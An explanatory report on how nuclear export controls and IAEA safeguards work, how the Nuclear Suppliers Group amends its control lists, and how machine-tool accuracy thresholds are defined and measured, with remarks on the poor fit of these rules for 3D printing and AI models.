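# Updating nuclear export controls and international safeguards for AI, 3D printing and precision machine tools

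## How nuclear export controls and safeguards work together

Nuclear export controls are national rules that require a company to get a government licence before it sends nuclear goods, or industrial goods useful to a nuclear programme, to another country. Nuclear safeguards are the accounting checks, inspections and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The seller's government decides on the licence before delivery, and the IAEA carries out inspections in the buyer's country afterwards. Since the 1970s, supplier governments have generally required buyers of reactors, fuel or enrichment equipment to accept IAEA inspection as a condition of the sale.

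Two informal groups of supplier governments, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), agree which goods need this treatment and on what terms. They drew up their lists mainly for physical goods, so the lists suit precision machine tools well enough but are a poor fit for digital files for metal 3D printers and AI models that help with engineering design. What either group can do about these files and models depends first on the wording of one treaty clause.

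### Article III.2 and the Zangger Committee

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and treats every other country as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article III.2, each party promises not to provide certain goods to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless IAEA safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved. These goods include source material (natural or depleted uranium and thorium), special fissionable material (plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium), and equipment and non-nuclear material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material.

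Under that wording, safeguards apply to the nuclear material, so a country that buys a reactor vessel accepts inspection of the fuel that will go into it. The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so a supplier that classified a pump as ordinary industrial equipment could sell it without conditions and take the contract from a competitor that read the clause more strictly.

Fifteen states, some of them not yet parties to the treaty, met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, with Professor Claude Zangger of Switzerland in the chair. According to a working paper for the 2026 treaty review conference (Zangger Committee, 2026), they wanted to agree on a definition of the phrase and on shared export conditions "on a basis of fair commercial competition". They set out their understandings in two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment. The working paper dates the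 consensus to 1972, while an older official history in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) dates the memoranda to August 1974. The IAEA published the memoranda that September. They soon became known as the trigger list, because exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards in the receiving country.

The Committee attached three conditions to the list. The recipient must not divert the nuclear material to explosives, must place the material and the transferred equipment under IAEA safeguards, and must not re-export to a country that refuses safeguards on the re-exported item. All three apply to sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT. Today those include India, Israel and Pakistan, which the treaty does not count as nuclear-weapon states because none had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

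### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the dual-use list

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, while the Zangger Committee was finishing its work. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Reitmann's 2025 brief for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, explains that the plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. India had bought both for peaceful purposes. The following year seven supplier countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan) began meeting in London to tighten the terms of supply. They needed a separate forum partly because France, a major supplier, had not joined the NPT and so was not in the Zangger Committee. In 1978 the enlarged London group published guidelines with a trigger list that borrowed from the Committee's. The group then did little until 1991.

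Iraq was a party to the NPT and had IAEA inspectors in the country, yet it ran a secret weapons programme. It bought dual-use goods that no nuclear list covered and used them to build trigger-list items at home, according to the NSG's history, circulated in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). (The NSG's text refers only to "one state party"; Reitmann names Iraq.) A list of finished nuclear equipment does little against a buyer who can purchase the means of making that equipment. The same reasoning underlies later arguments about machine tools, printers and design software.

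At a meeting in Warsaw in 1992, the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) therefore adopted a second set of guidelines, with a dual-use list. The NSG's *Guidelines Part 2* applies the list to items that can make "a major contribution" to a nuclear explosive activity or to nuclear work outside safeguards, but that also have non-nuclear uses. Its six categories run from industrial equipment and materials to test equipment and components for explosive devices. While the trigger list gives examples and leaves governments to judge whether an item is especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, the dual-use list is definitive. Its narrow technical descriptions are meant to cover only goods that are both significant and controllable, and they let an exporter of machine tools compare a data sheet with the number on the list.

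The Warsaw meeting also tightened the conditions for supplying trigger-list goods. Until then, a recipient could accept safeguards on a purchased reactor and keep other facilities closed to inspectors. From 1992, the NSG's members required any non-nuclear-weapon state receiving new supplies to have safeguards on all of its nuclear material.

| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
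| First meetings | 1971 | 1975 |
| Membership | 39 governments, all parties to the NPT | 48 governments, including all 39 Zangger members |
| Basis | Interpretation of Article III.2 | Political commitment to shared guidelines |
| Binding in international law | No | No |
| Goods | Nuclear material; equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use | The same, plus dual-use goods |
| Technology and software | Outside its scope | Within scope when tied to a listed item |
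| Safeguards condition | Safeguards on the supplied items and related material, for recipients outside the NPT | Safeguards on all the recipient's nuclear material, for trigger-list exports to non-nuclear-weapon states |

Brazil, Cyprus, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Mexico and Serbia belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) but not to the smaller Zangger Committee. Six other governments, including India, Israel and Pakistan, have declared that they will follow the NSG's guidelines without taking part in its decisions, and nobody in the group verifies those declarations.

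Article III.2 binds the parties to the NPT, but the Zangger understandings "have no status in international law", according to the history in the NPT Briefing Book, and the NSG's guidelines are not legally binding either. The NSG has no secretariat or general budget and does not vote on licence applications. Each government writes the lists into its own statutes and decides each application itself. In Britain the operative text is the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which puts nuclear equipment in one category and materials processing, including machine tools, in another. A firm that ships without a licence commits an offence under British law, but the NSG itself has no rules for firms. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 legally requires governments to run controls of some kind, but not to adopt the NSG's lists.

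The Zangger Committee also has a much narrower mandate than the NSG. It can list only what falls under Article III.2, and a milling machine that can cut both turbine blades and centrifuge parts is not "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear work. Neither is a general-purpose metal printer. AI tools face a further obstacle because Article III.2 covers material and equipment but, as Argentina told the 2022 review conference on the NSG's behalf, not technology such as design information for a reactor. A machine built solely to handle plutonium could still qualify, but most machine tools, printers and AI tools cannot. Unless the parties amended the treaty, any multilateral nuclear control on them would have to come through the NSG.

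### Two exports, from application to delivery

Suppose a British manufacturer has a contract to supply a utility in a non-nuclear-weapon state with a main coolant pump built for a nuclear power reactor. The pump is a trigger-list item, and the UK government's *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'* describes what happens next.

The manufacturer applies to the Export Control Joint Unit, the British licensing authority. It describes the end use and the wider project, names a contact at the utility, lists the countries in which the pump's parts originated, and refers to any earlier applications for the same buyer. The unit confirms that the pump is on the trigger list. Officials in the energy ministry then compare the sale with the NSG's guidelines and write to the buyer's government, which has to give four assurances:

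- it will not use the item in a nuclear weapon;
- it properly protects nuclear material on its territory against theft and misuse;
- a safeguards agreement covers the material, with a backup to that agreement;
- it will not re-export the item or its products without British consent.

The answer often comes as a note verbale, a formal diplomatic note, but an existing nuclear cooperation agreement can take its place. British officials tell exporters to allow four months. Some governments reply in weeks, and a small fraction of cases take more than a year, often because the recipient's officials rarely see such requests and want to understand them first. If the pump contains trigger-list parts from a third country, Britain also asks that country's government for consent.

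These requests follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), which the IAEA reissued in April 2026 with later decisions. The recipient must already have an agreement in force that places all nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. As a backup, if that agreement ends, the recipient must conclude a new one covering the supplied items and whatever it has made with them. If the IAEA finds that it can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and recipient should work out their own means of verification. If the recipient refuses, it should let the supplier take the goods back. Under an overriding principle that the NSG adopted in 1994 with Iraq in mind, a government should authorise the sale only when satisfied that it will not contribute to proliferation, even if the paperwork is complete.

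Suppliers apply stricter terms to exports of enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce weapons-usable material. The recipient must be an NPT party that fully complies with the treaty, follow the NSG's guidelines and, in most cases, have an Additional Protocol in force. For an enrichment plant, suppliers should also seek a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent.

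The pump needs none of that. Britain issues the licence, perhaps on condition that the manufacturer report each shipment. After the utility installs the pump, IAEA inspectors verify the fuel in the reactor. They do not have to track the pump, because the fuel is what could end up in a weapon.

Suppose an aerospace firm in the same country orders a numerically controlled milling machine from another British company, and the machine is accurate enough to fall under the machine-tool entry on the dual-use list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) governs the sale. Licensing officers start with the risk of diversion. They check whether the machine suits the stated purpose, whether that purpose suits the buyer, and whether the buyer has taken part in secret or illegal procurement or diverted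 an earlier purchase. They also consider whether the buyer's government keeps its non-proliferation commitments and runs effective export controls. If another NSG government has already refused the same sale, the officers consult it before they decide, so that a buyer cannot simply try one supplier after another.

Before granting the licence, the supplier government should obtain a statement from the buyer of what the machine is for and where it will be located, and an assurance that neither the machine nor any replica of it will be used for nuclear explosive activity or unsafeguarded nuclear fuel-cycle work. If the destination country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier government should also secure the right to approve any resale to a third country. The licence covers the machine and the minimum technical information the buyer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it.

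The controls on the milling machine are much lighter than those on the pump. A safeguards agreement over all nuclear material is a precondition for exporting the pump, but only one factor among several for the machine. The pump requires formal promises from a government, whereas the dual-use guidelines do not specify who must give the assurance about the machine. The difference widens after delivery, because an aerospace factory holds no nuclear material, so IAEA inspectors have no routine reason to visit it. The guidelines also do not require the supplier to check later that the machine is still where the buyer said it would be. Nearly all of the protection therefore depends on officials' judgement before shipment. A machine not accurate enough to meet the list's threshold needs no licence on nuclear grounds unless a catch-all control applies because of a link to a nuclear explosive activity.

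### What each safeguards agreement covers

The pump's buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under such an agreement, a state declares all its nuclear material in peaceful activities, keeps accounts of it and admits inspectors who check those accounts against what they find. The NPT requires every non-nuclear-weapon state that joins to conclude one. India, Israel and Pakistan have an older type of agreement that covers only particular facilities, equipment or material. This type is based on the 1965 safeguards system, which is reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary agreements for civilian facilities they choose.

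Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and inspectors there were checking what it had declared. The Additional Protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, responded to that failure. A state that adds one to its comprehensive agreement tells the IAEA about much more than its stocks of material, including its nuclear-related research and manufacturing, and gives inspectors access to more places. The state also reports its exports of items listed in an annex, which Reitmann notes drew on the NSG's trigger list. Such a report would include the British pump but not the milling machine.

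An Additional Protocol makes it possible for the IAEA to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, but does not guarantee that conclusion. According to the IAEA's report for 2024, reposted as Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force and 137 of those also had Additional Protocols. The IAEA reached the conclusion for 75 of the 137. For 61 others, it could reach it only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed, which can take years. By June 2025, the IAEA counted 138 states with both agreements.

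That left about 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol at the end of 2024. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 47, and another four non-nuclear-armed states that have neither. Some of the 45 have little or no nuclear material and hold a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine inspection. The IAEA's board decided in 2005 that the original version of that protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system, but according to the IAEA, 15 states still had it at the end of 2024.

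For ordinary trigger-list goods, the NSG requires only the comprehensive agreement. A supplier can therefore follow the guidelines and still sell the reactor pump to a country where the IAEA has no firm basis for ruling out a hidden programme. The supplier's knowledge of suspicious purchases might help the inspectors there, and the IAEA has long wanted to see the notices of refused exports that NSG governments send one another. Reitmann reports that those governments have not agreed to share the notices, because some fear exposing the commercial secrets in them.

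## How suppliers change the control lists

Officials assess items such as coolant pumps and milling machines against control lists, some of which were negotiated decades ago. To add a technology or correct an outdated entry, all 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) must agree on the wording, and each must then write it into its own law. The whole process is quick if it takes two years. The NSG took ten years just to agree on one correction to the entries for equipment used in gas centrifuges (the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium).

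### From proposal to national law

The NSG has no staff, so a proposal has to come from a member government. It goes first to the Consultative Group, in which Vienna-based diplomats and officials from capitals run the NSG's business between annual meetings. According to Reitmann, the group meets at least twice a year, in April and November. It refers technical questions to the Technical Experts Group, where nuclear scientists and practitioners draft the entry. Much of the drafting is finding numbers, such as a diameter, temperature or pressure, that separate the equipment a weapons programme would want from the equipment ordinary industry buys. The experts report back to the Consultative Group, and the agreed text goes to the Plenary, the yearly meeting of all members, usually in July.

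The Plenary decides by consensus, so one government that objects to a single number in an entry can hold it up. Consensus has become harder to reach in the supplier groups since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although the NSG agreed on list changes in each of the next three years. The meetings are confidential. In the NSG history that the IAEA circulated in May 2026, members defend the confidentiality by saying that people speak more frankly in private and therefore agree more easily. But outsiders see only the proposals that succeed. If one government has proposed an entry for metal 3D printers and another has blocked it, the public record would not show it.

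Reitmann notes that some governments send their Vienna diplomats to the experts' meetings instead of specialists, and that some do not attend regularly. This matters little when the experts are discussing a familiar valve or pump, but when the technology is unfamiliar, some governments consent to numbers that none of their own experts helped to work out.

After each year's Plenary, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) posts the changes on its website, in what its *Guidelines* page calls a "preliminary" update. Every three years, the chair sends the changes to the IAEA, which publishes them officially. Governments can act on the yearly notice or wait for the IAEA's version. The NSG encourages prompt adoption but sets no deadline. The latest cycle ended on 21 April 2026, when the IAEA published the decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to the NSG's slides for the 2026 treaty review conference.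 A government that waited for that text would have started work on a July 2023 amendment two years and nine months after its diplomats agreed to it.

The Zangger Committee amends its trigger list by consensus too. In 2007 its members agreed on a procedure to make it easier to align that list with the NSG's.

### What "significant" and "controllable" demand

The NSG tests whether a dual-use item is "significant" and "controllable". Its published history does not define either term, so readers have to infer the meaning from the guidelines and from the items members have added to and removed from the control list.

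Significance corresponds to the "major contribution" standard in the guidelines. The government proposing a new entry has to identify a step in making nuclear material or a weapon that the technology makes possible or much easier, and a threshold above which it does so. If a buyer could get nearly the same result with unlisted tools, the case for listing the technology is weak.

An item is controllable if a licence requirement would keep it from the wrong buyer. Reitmann explains that the Technical Experts Group discusses removing items that have become too widely available for governments to control. Items already sold by firms in many countries outside the NSG are therefore poor candidates for listing, however useful they might be to a weapons programme. Officials also need a description that lets a customs officer recognise the item in a crate.

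A new technology may meet these tests at different times. When only a few firms make it, a licence requirement could work, but nobody can yet show that the technology matters to a weapons programme. By the time the evidence exists, there may be too many suppliers for licensing to work. Metal 3D printers pose a version of this problem, and AI models pose a harder one. If a developer has released a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it run) for anyone to download, the model is not controllable in any ordinary sense, even if someone proves that it is significant. A model that a company keeps on its own servers might still meet the tests.

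### What the amendments have covered

The largest revision of the lists began at the NSG's 2010 Plenary in Christchurch, New Zealand, where members agreed to review every entry on both lists. Their technical experts met regularly for three years, and the 2013 Plenary in Prague completed the work with 54 agreed amendments. (*DIS-15-01*, a discussion paper from the Canadian nuclear regulator, CNSC, gives 53 amendments and a start date of 2009.) The Prague meeting also set up the Technical Experts Group to keep the lists current. The Consultative Group may ask it to examine whether the lists take proper account of "new and emerging technologies", so the experts need no new mandate to consider AI or 3D printing.

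The changes they have published since then have been more traditional. At the 2019 Plenary, members clarified an entry on equipment for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in some nuclear weapons, and replaced an outdated unit of mass in another entry. According to a notification published by the IAEA, a change to the general note on software exempted software that a buyer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair equipment already exported under licence. It is the only change described here that deals directly with software, and it loosened the controls.

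In July 2023 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group changed three dual-use entries, and the group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) gives the reasons. One change narrowed the entry on platinum-coated catalysts to water-resistant ones used to recover tritium and to make or upgrade heavy water. (Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and some reactors use it to sustain the chain reaction.) Another adjusted the temperatures, pressures and materials in the entry for hydrogen distillation columns to reflect newer ways of producing heavy water. The third changed the entry on composite tubes for centrifuges.

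The public record for 2024 is less detailed. Tropepi (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi, on behalf of the Chair*, reported that members endorsed a five-year review of enrichment technology and commercial practice, which found no need to change the special terms for enrichment exports. Members also agreed on changes to the control lists that year, but Tropepi did not describe them. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/06* (2025), a British notice from March 2025, lists the NSG changes that Britain was about to adopt, including an entry for instruments that measure very high velocities. The NSG's table of 2023 dual-use changes does not mention that entry, so the amendment probably dates from 2024.

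In 2025 the NSG changed the entry for turboexpanders, machines that cool a gas by expanding it through a turbine. Members lowered the outlet temperatures in the entry to match how the machines run and added helium to the gases it covers.

That November the Zangger Committee amended its own list. According to its working paper for the 2026 review conference, exporters now need to treat deuterium and heavy water as trigger-list items only if they are for use in a reactor. The Committee also updated its text on heavy-water plants, apparently following the NSG, since the British notice had already listed changes to the matching entries. Five years earlier it had removed nuclear-grade graphite not intended for reactors. The deuterium and graphite changes both eased trade in materials with ordinary industrial uses.

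None of these amendments dealt with AI or 3D printing. Most of the recent ones concern heavy water, tritium or centrifuges, which governments have been trying to control since the 1970s. Britain's 2025 update included a change aimed at chips for training AI, but it amended an existing national control rather than a Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) entry. In late June 2026, the latest list change on the NSG website was from July 2025, and the NSG is not known to have published any list change from a 2026 Plenary.

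### The centrifuge diameter, 2010 to 2026

The rotor of a gas centrifuge is a thin-walled tube that manufacturers can make from carbon-fibre composite, so composite tubes of suitable size have their own entry on the dual-use list. During the 2010–2013 review, the NSG raised the maximum diameter of centrifuges covered by the trigger list from 400 mm to 650 mm. It made the same change for filament-winding machines, which wrap fibre into tubes, but kept the 400 mm limit for composite tubes and for some of the tooling that shapes rotors and their flexible joints.

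Members corrected the tooling entries at the Warsaw Plenary in June 2022 and the tube entry at the Buenos Aires Plenary in July 2023, ten years after Prague. In the meantime, if a firm made a composite tube 500 mm across especially for a centrifuge, the tube was a trigger-list item and the machine that wound it was on the dual-use list. But if the firm sold it as a general-purpose tube, the tube entry did not cover it, and the firm could export it without a nuclear licence unless a catch-all control applied. The NSG said it made the correction for consistency with the earlier changes, and did not mention any buyer who had exploited the gap.

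The 2023 amendment also limited the entry to tubes with walls no more than 12 mm thick. A tube 300 mm across with a 15 mm wall had needed a licence under the old text but no longer did. Without the new limit, raising the maximum diameter would have brought more thick-walled industrial tubes under control, with no obvious benefit.

Agreement in Buenos Aires did not change any country's law. Britain planned to adopt the new tube entry in spring 2025, and the IAEA did not publish it officially until April 2026.

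### How long governments take

The United States amended its list on 18 August 2023, a month after the Buenos Aires meeting, but did not include the new tube entry. The Federal Register rule, *Commerce Control List* (2023), implemented decisions from 2019 and 2022 and a deletion that the NSG had agreed to in June 2017. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had issued an earlier rule in August 2014. The bureau said at the time that this rule implemented the final results of the fundamental review and understandings from 2005.

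| What the NSG agreed | Date agreed | Country | Date in national law | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra factor in reviewing licence applications | 2005 | United States | August 2014 | About 9 years |
| Final results of the fundamental review | June 2013 | United States | August 2014 | 14 months |
| Removal of certain heavy-water columns from the dual-use list | June 2017 | United States | August 2023 | 6 years 2 months |
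| Clarified tritium entry and new unit of mass | June 2019 | United States | August 2023 | 4 years 2 months |
| Rotor tooling up to 650 mm | June 2022 | United States | August 2023 | 14 months |
| Composite tubes up to 650 mm | July 2023 | United Kingdom | Spring 2025 (planned) | Just under 2 years |

These cases show how much the delay can vary within one country, but a few cases from two countries do not give an average for the NSG's 48 members. Public consultation cannot explain the four-year wait for the 2019 changes, because American law exempted the rule from the usual requirement to propose it and invite comments. The changes were not complicated either, and one of them replaced "atomic mass units" with "u". Canada did consult the public, and in 2015 its regulator was still seeking comments on how to adopt the changes agreed in June 2013.

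Only two of the five entries in the 2023 rule, those on rotor tooling, widened the controls, so adopting the others late did not leave dangerous goods uncontrolled. The heavy-water columns that the rule removed had been on both NSG lists and remained on the trigger list, so the delay in removing them mainly meant outdated paperwork for exporters. But until the tooling controls were widened, an American firm could sell a 500 mm rotor-forming mandrel without a licence, while a competitor needed one in any country that had adopted the Warsaw decision at once.

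### Whether faster revision would be better

The tritium entry shows why governments take care over wording. Before 2019, the text could have led officials to control every purification system that used metal hydrides (compounds of metal and hydrogen). The NSG had meant to cover only systems that purify hydrogen isotopes, and fixed the problem by adding two words and changing an "and" to an "or". A similar mistake in a hurried entry for 3D printers could require licences for thousands of harmless sales. The need for consensus also gives exporters some assurance that their competitors will eventually face the same rule.

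Supporters of the present pace can also point out that unlisted items can still be controlled, because the guidelines have included a catch-all since 2004. But the catch-all works only if someone suspects the buyer. A front company with a believable order for aerospace parts gives the exporter and the licensing officer little reason to use it, whereas a listed item needs a licence whoever the buyer is.

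The centrifuge case weakens the argument that slow revision produces careful lists. By 2013 the NSG had decided that 650 mm was the right limit for centrifuges, but it took nine more years to correct the entry for tooling and ten to correct the entry for tubes. The wall-thickness limit did improve the tube entry, but a routine check of linked entries could have led the NSG to consider that limit in 2013.

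The NSG could remove much of the delay without giving up consensus or precise wording. Its experts could check every related entry whenever they change a parameter, and the chair could send changes to the IAEA each year. Governments could also set a deadline for adopting the changes they have agreed. The two 14-month cases in the United States suggest that a one-year target would be demanding but not unreasonable.

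Such reforms would improve controls on machine tools more than controls on AI. Suppose the experts first discuss a proposal in November and agree on it in April, and the Plenary adopts it in July. If countries then take another 14 months to change their laws, the new entry takes effect 22 months after the first discussion. A limit on how accurately a machine can position a cutting tool may still make sense by then, but a limit on the size or test scores of an AI model probably would not, because developers release more capable models several times a year.

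## Precision machine tools and the accuracy thresholds

A numerically controlled machine tool shapes metal by moving a cutting tool and a workpiece relative to each other along several axes. A linear axis is a slide that travels in a straight line, while a rotary axis turns the workpiece or tilts the tool. The control unit reads numeric instructions and moves each axis to the specified position. Whether a machine belongs on the dual-use list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) depends largely on how close each linear axis comes to its instructed position and how many axes the control unit can move together.

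Accuracy matters because errors in how a machine tool's axes move cause errors in the part it makes. Centrifuge rotors spin so fast that small errors in shape can wreck them, and some weapon components also need close tolerances. The NSG's main accuracy limit for machine tools is 6 µm (thousandths of a millimetre), less than a tenth of the width of a human hair.

The number of axes determines which shapes a machine can cut without someone repositioning the part. Each time the part is unclamped and turned over, a new alignment error is introduced. A lathe with two coordinated axes can cut a curved profile on a round part. A milling machine with three linear and two rotary axes can keep its tool at the right angle to a surface that curves in every direction. The NSG counts only axes under "contouring control", meaning that the controller varies their speeds relative to one another to trace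 the desired shape, so a table that turns to a new angle and locks there before cutting starts does not count.

Neither property distinguishes a weapons workshop from a jet-engine factory, which needs the same machines to make turbine blades. A patient machinist can also make good parts on a mediocre machine by measuring and recutting them. The thresholds mark roughly where the work becomes much easier, and the licensing officer still has to judge the buyer.

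### What entry 1.B.2 covers

Entry 1.B.2 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list covers machines that remove or cut metals, ceramics or composites if, according to the maker's specifications, they can be fitted with electronics for contouring control in two or more axes. A maker therefore cannot avoid the entry by shipping the machine without its control unit. The entry also applies to second-hand machines.

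| Type of machine | Accuracy test (any linear axis) | Axis tests | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning (lathes) | Better than 6 µm, if the machine can cut diameters above 35 mm | None | Lathes that take only bar stock up to 42 mm and cannot hold a chuck |
| Milling | Better than 6 µm | Two or more contouring rotary axes, or five or more coordinated axes | Machines with more than 2 m of x-axis travel and x-axis accuracy worse than 30 µm |
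| Grinding | Better than 4 µm | Same as for milling | Cylindrical grinders for work up to 150 mm, with x, z and c axes only; some jig grinders |
| Electrical discharge, except wire type (erodes metal with sparks) | None | Two or more contouring rotary axes | None |

A milling or grinding machine needs a licence if it meets any one of the tests for its type. A machine that can both turn and mill is subject to the tests for both. Machines that can make only gears, crankshafts, camshafts, cutting tools or extruder worms are exempt.

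These figures come from the July 2023 text. The EU's *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), which follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group's (NSG) July 2024 text, lists no change to the matching EU entry. The NSG updated its dual-use list again in July 2025, but the known change concerned turboexpanders, so the machine-tool limits are probably still the same.

### Five milling machines of one model

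The NSG requires the machine and the measuring equipment to stay at the same temperature for twelve hours before an axis is measured, while the slides run back and forth as they will in the test. A metre of steel grows by about 12 µm when it warms by one degree, twice the main limit of 6 µm, so a draught from a loading door could spoil the result. The measuring equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the machine, which means 1.5 µm or better for a 6 µm axis. The tester then runs the axis at full speed from one end of its travel to the other, stopping at a series of target positions.

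Testing every machine this way would be slow, so a government may accept a stated accuracy for the whole model. The maker measures five machines and averages the results for each linear axis. Suppose five milling machines measure 6.2, 5.9, 6.4, 6.1 and 5.7 µm on the x-axis:

(6.2 + 5.9 + 6.4 + 6.1 + 5.7) ÷ 5 = 30.3 ÷ 5 = 6.06 µm

The limit is "better (less) than 6 µm", so the x-axis average does not bring the model under control, even though two of the five machines are below it. If the government insisted on individual tests, only those two would need licences. The maker repeats the calculation for the y-axis and z-axis, and an average of 5.9 µm on either would bring the whole model under control.

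An average is easier to administer than individual tests, but a model this close to the limit can fall on either side of it by chance. If the machine that measured 6.4 µm had measured 6.0, the average would have been 5.98 µm and every machine of the model would have needed a licence. The five results have a standard deviation of 0.27 µm, so the standard error of their average is about 0.12 µm, twice the 0.06 µm between the average and the limit. If 6.06 µm is the model's true average, another five machines would average below 6 µm about three times in ten. The entry does not specify who picks the five machines or whether the choice must be random.

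National wording can also change whether a machine needs a licence. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Category 2—Materials Processing* applies the milling limit to machines with an accuracy "equal to or less" than 6 µm, so a model that averages exactly 6.00 µm needs a licence there but not under the NSG's text.

Because the stated accuracy is close to the limit, the maker must reaffirm it every eighteen months. The rule covers uncontrolled lathes and milling machines with a stated accuracy of 8 µm or better on any axis, and uncontrolled grinders at 6 µm or better. The NSG's text does not explain the rule, but makers often improve a machine without renaming it. If better bearings or more careful assembly improved this model's accuracy by about 1 per cent, it would come under control. The rule sets no schedule for reaffirming the accuracy of a model that starts at 8.5 µm, however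 much it improves later.

Now suppose the machines have three linear axes and one rotary axis, and the maker brings out a version whose table also tilts under contouring control. The new version has two contouring rotary axes and five coordinated axes, so it meets both axis tests and needs a licence whatever its accuracy. Even a version accurate only to 40 µm would need one, because the exemption for coarse machines applies only when the x-axis travels more than 2 m. A second rotary axis parallel to the first would not count, since it adds little to the shapes the machine can cut.

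### Two ways to measure a machine

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a separate group of governments that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has its own machine-tool entry. Hong Kong's list includes both the Wassenaar entry (2B001) and the NSG entry (2B201). Wassenaar's limit for a lathe with less than a metre of travel is 0.9 µm, while the NSG's is 6 µm. The two limits apply to different quantities, so the smaller figure is not necessarily stricter.

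Suppose a tester sends a slide to the 400 mm mark five times, always from the left, and records how far it stops from the mark. In ISO's *Test code for machine tools* (2011), a draft of the standard that Wassenaar now uses, each reading is a positioning deviation:

deviation = actual position − target position

The average of the five deviations is the systematic error at that mark, which may come from a slight inaccuracy in the machine's internal scale. Their scatter shows how consistently the slide returns to the same position. If the tester approaches from the right instead, the average usually shifts because of slack in the drive, and the size of the shift is called the reversal value. The tester repeats these measurements at several marks along the axis.

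Wassenaar uses unidirectional positioning repeatability, which measures only how much the readings scatter when the machine approaches a position from one direction. It equals four standard deviations of the readings at the position where they scatter most. The tester calculates it for each direction and reports the smaller result. The NSG uses positioning accuracy, which also includes systematic errors and slack. Under the 1988 standard, the tester calculates the average plus and minus three standard deviations at each position, in each direction, then subtracts the lowest value on the axis from the highest.

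If the standard deviation *s* is the same everywhere on the axis, the two calculations reduce to:

- repeatability = 4*s*
- accuracy = range of the average deviations + 6*s*

The table applies them to three imaginary lathes, each with less than a metre of travel.

| | Range of average deviations | *s* | Repeatability (4*s*) | Accuracy (range + 6*s*) | Under the Wassenaar entry? | Under the NSG entry? |
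|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lathe A | 2 µm | 0.2 µm | 0.8 µm | 3.2 µm | Yes | Yes |
| Lathe B | 6 µm | 0.2 µm | 0.8 µm | 7.2 µm | Yes | No |
| Lathe C | 2 µm | 0.3 µm | 1.2 µm | 3.8 µm | No | Yes |

Lathes A and B both have a repeatability of 0.8 µm, but their accuracies differ by 4 µm. No formula can recover that difference from repeatability, because repeatability does not measure systematic error. Accuracy cannot be converted to repeatability either, since an accuracy of 6 µm can come from a poor scale with little scatter or a good scale with a lot of scatter.

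The two entries also treat five-axis machines differently. Under the NSG entry, five coordinated axes are normally enough to require a licence. The Wassenaar entry covers a five-axis milling machine only if it also has a repeatability of 0.9 µm or better on an axis shorter than 1 m, 1.4 µm on an axis between 1 and 4 m, or 6 µm on a longer one. A five-axis milling machine that meets none of these thresholds may therefore be on a national list only because of the NSG.

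### Harmonising the two standards

Two accuracy figures may not be comparable if they come from different editions of ISO's *Test code for machine tools*. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists editions from 1988, 1997 and 2006, and the current one followed in 2014. Blackshaw (1997), in *Machine Tool Accuracy And Repeatability*, presented the 1997 revision as a new approach after nine years' experience with the old one. Morris, in *The importance of being repeatable*, explains that the revision changed how testers calculate repeatability and narrowed the band they use. The band went from six standard deviations to four, so the same machine now gets a smaller number, which makes it look more repeatable. ISO's record for the 2014 edition shows that it was reviewed and confirmed in February 2025. The NSG's July 2023 text still uses a method that ISO replaced in 1997.

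An exporter can easily compare the wrong data sheet figure with the NSG limit, because accuracy figures depend on the direction of travel as well as the edition of the test standard. Modern Machine Shop's *How Accurate Is Your Machining Center?* describes the forward, reverse and bidirectional accuracy figures that builders quote. A forward figure leaves out the slack in the drive, which the NSG's test includes.

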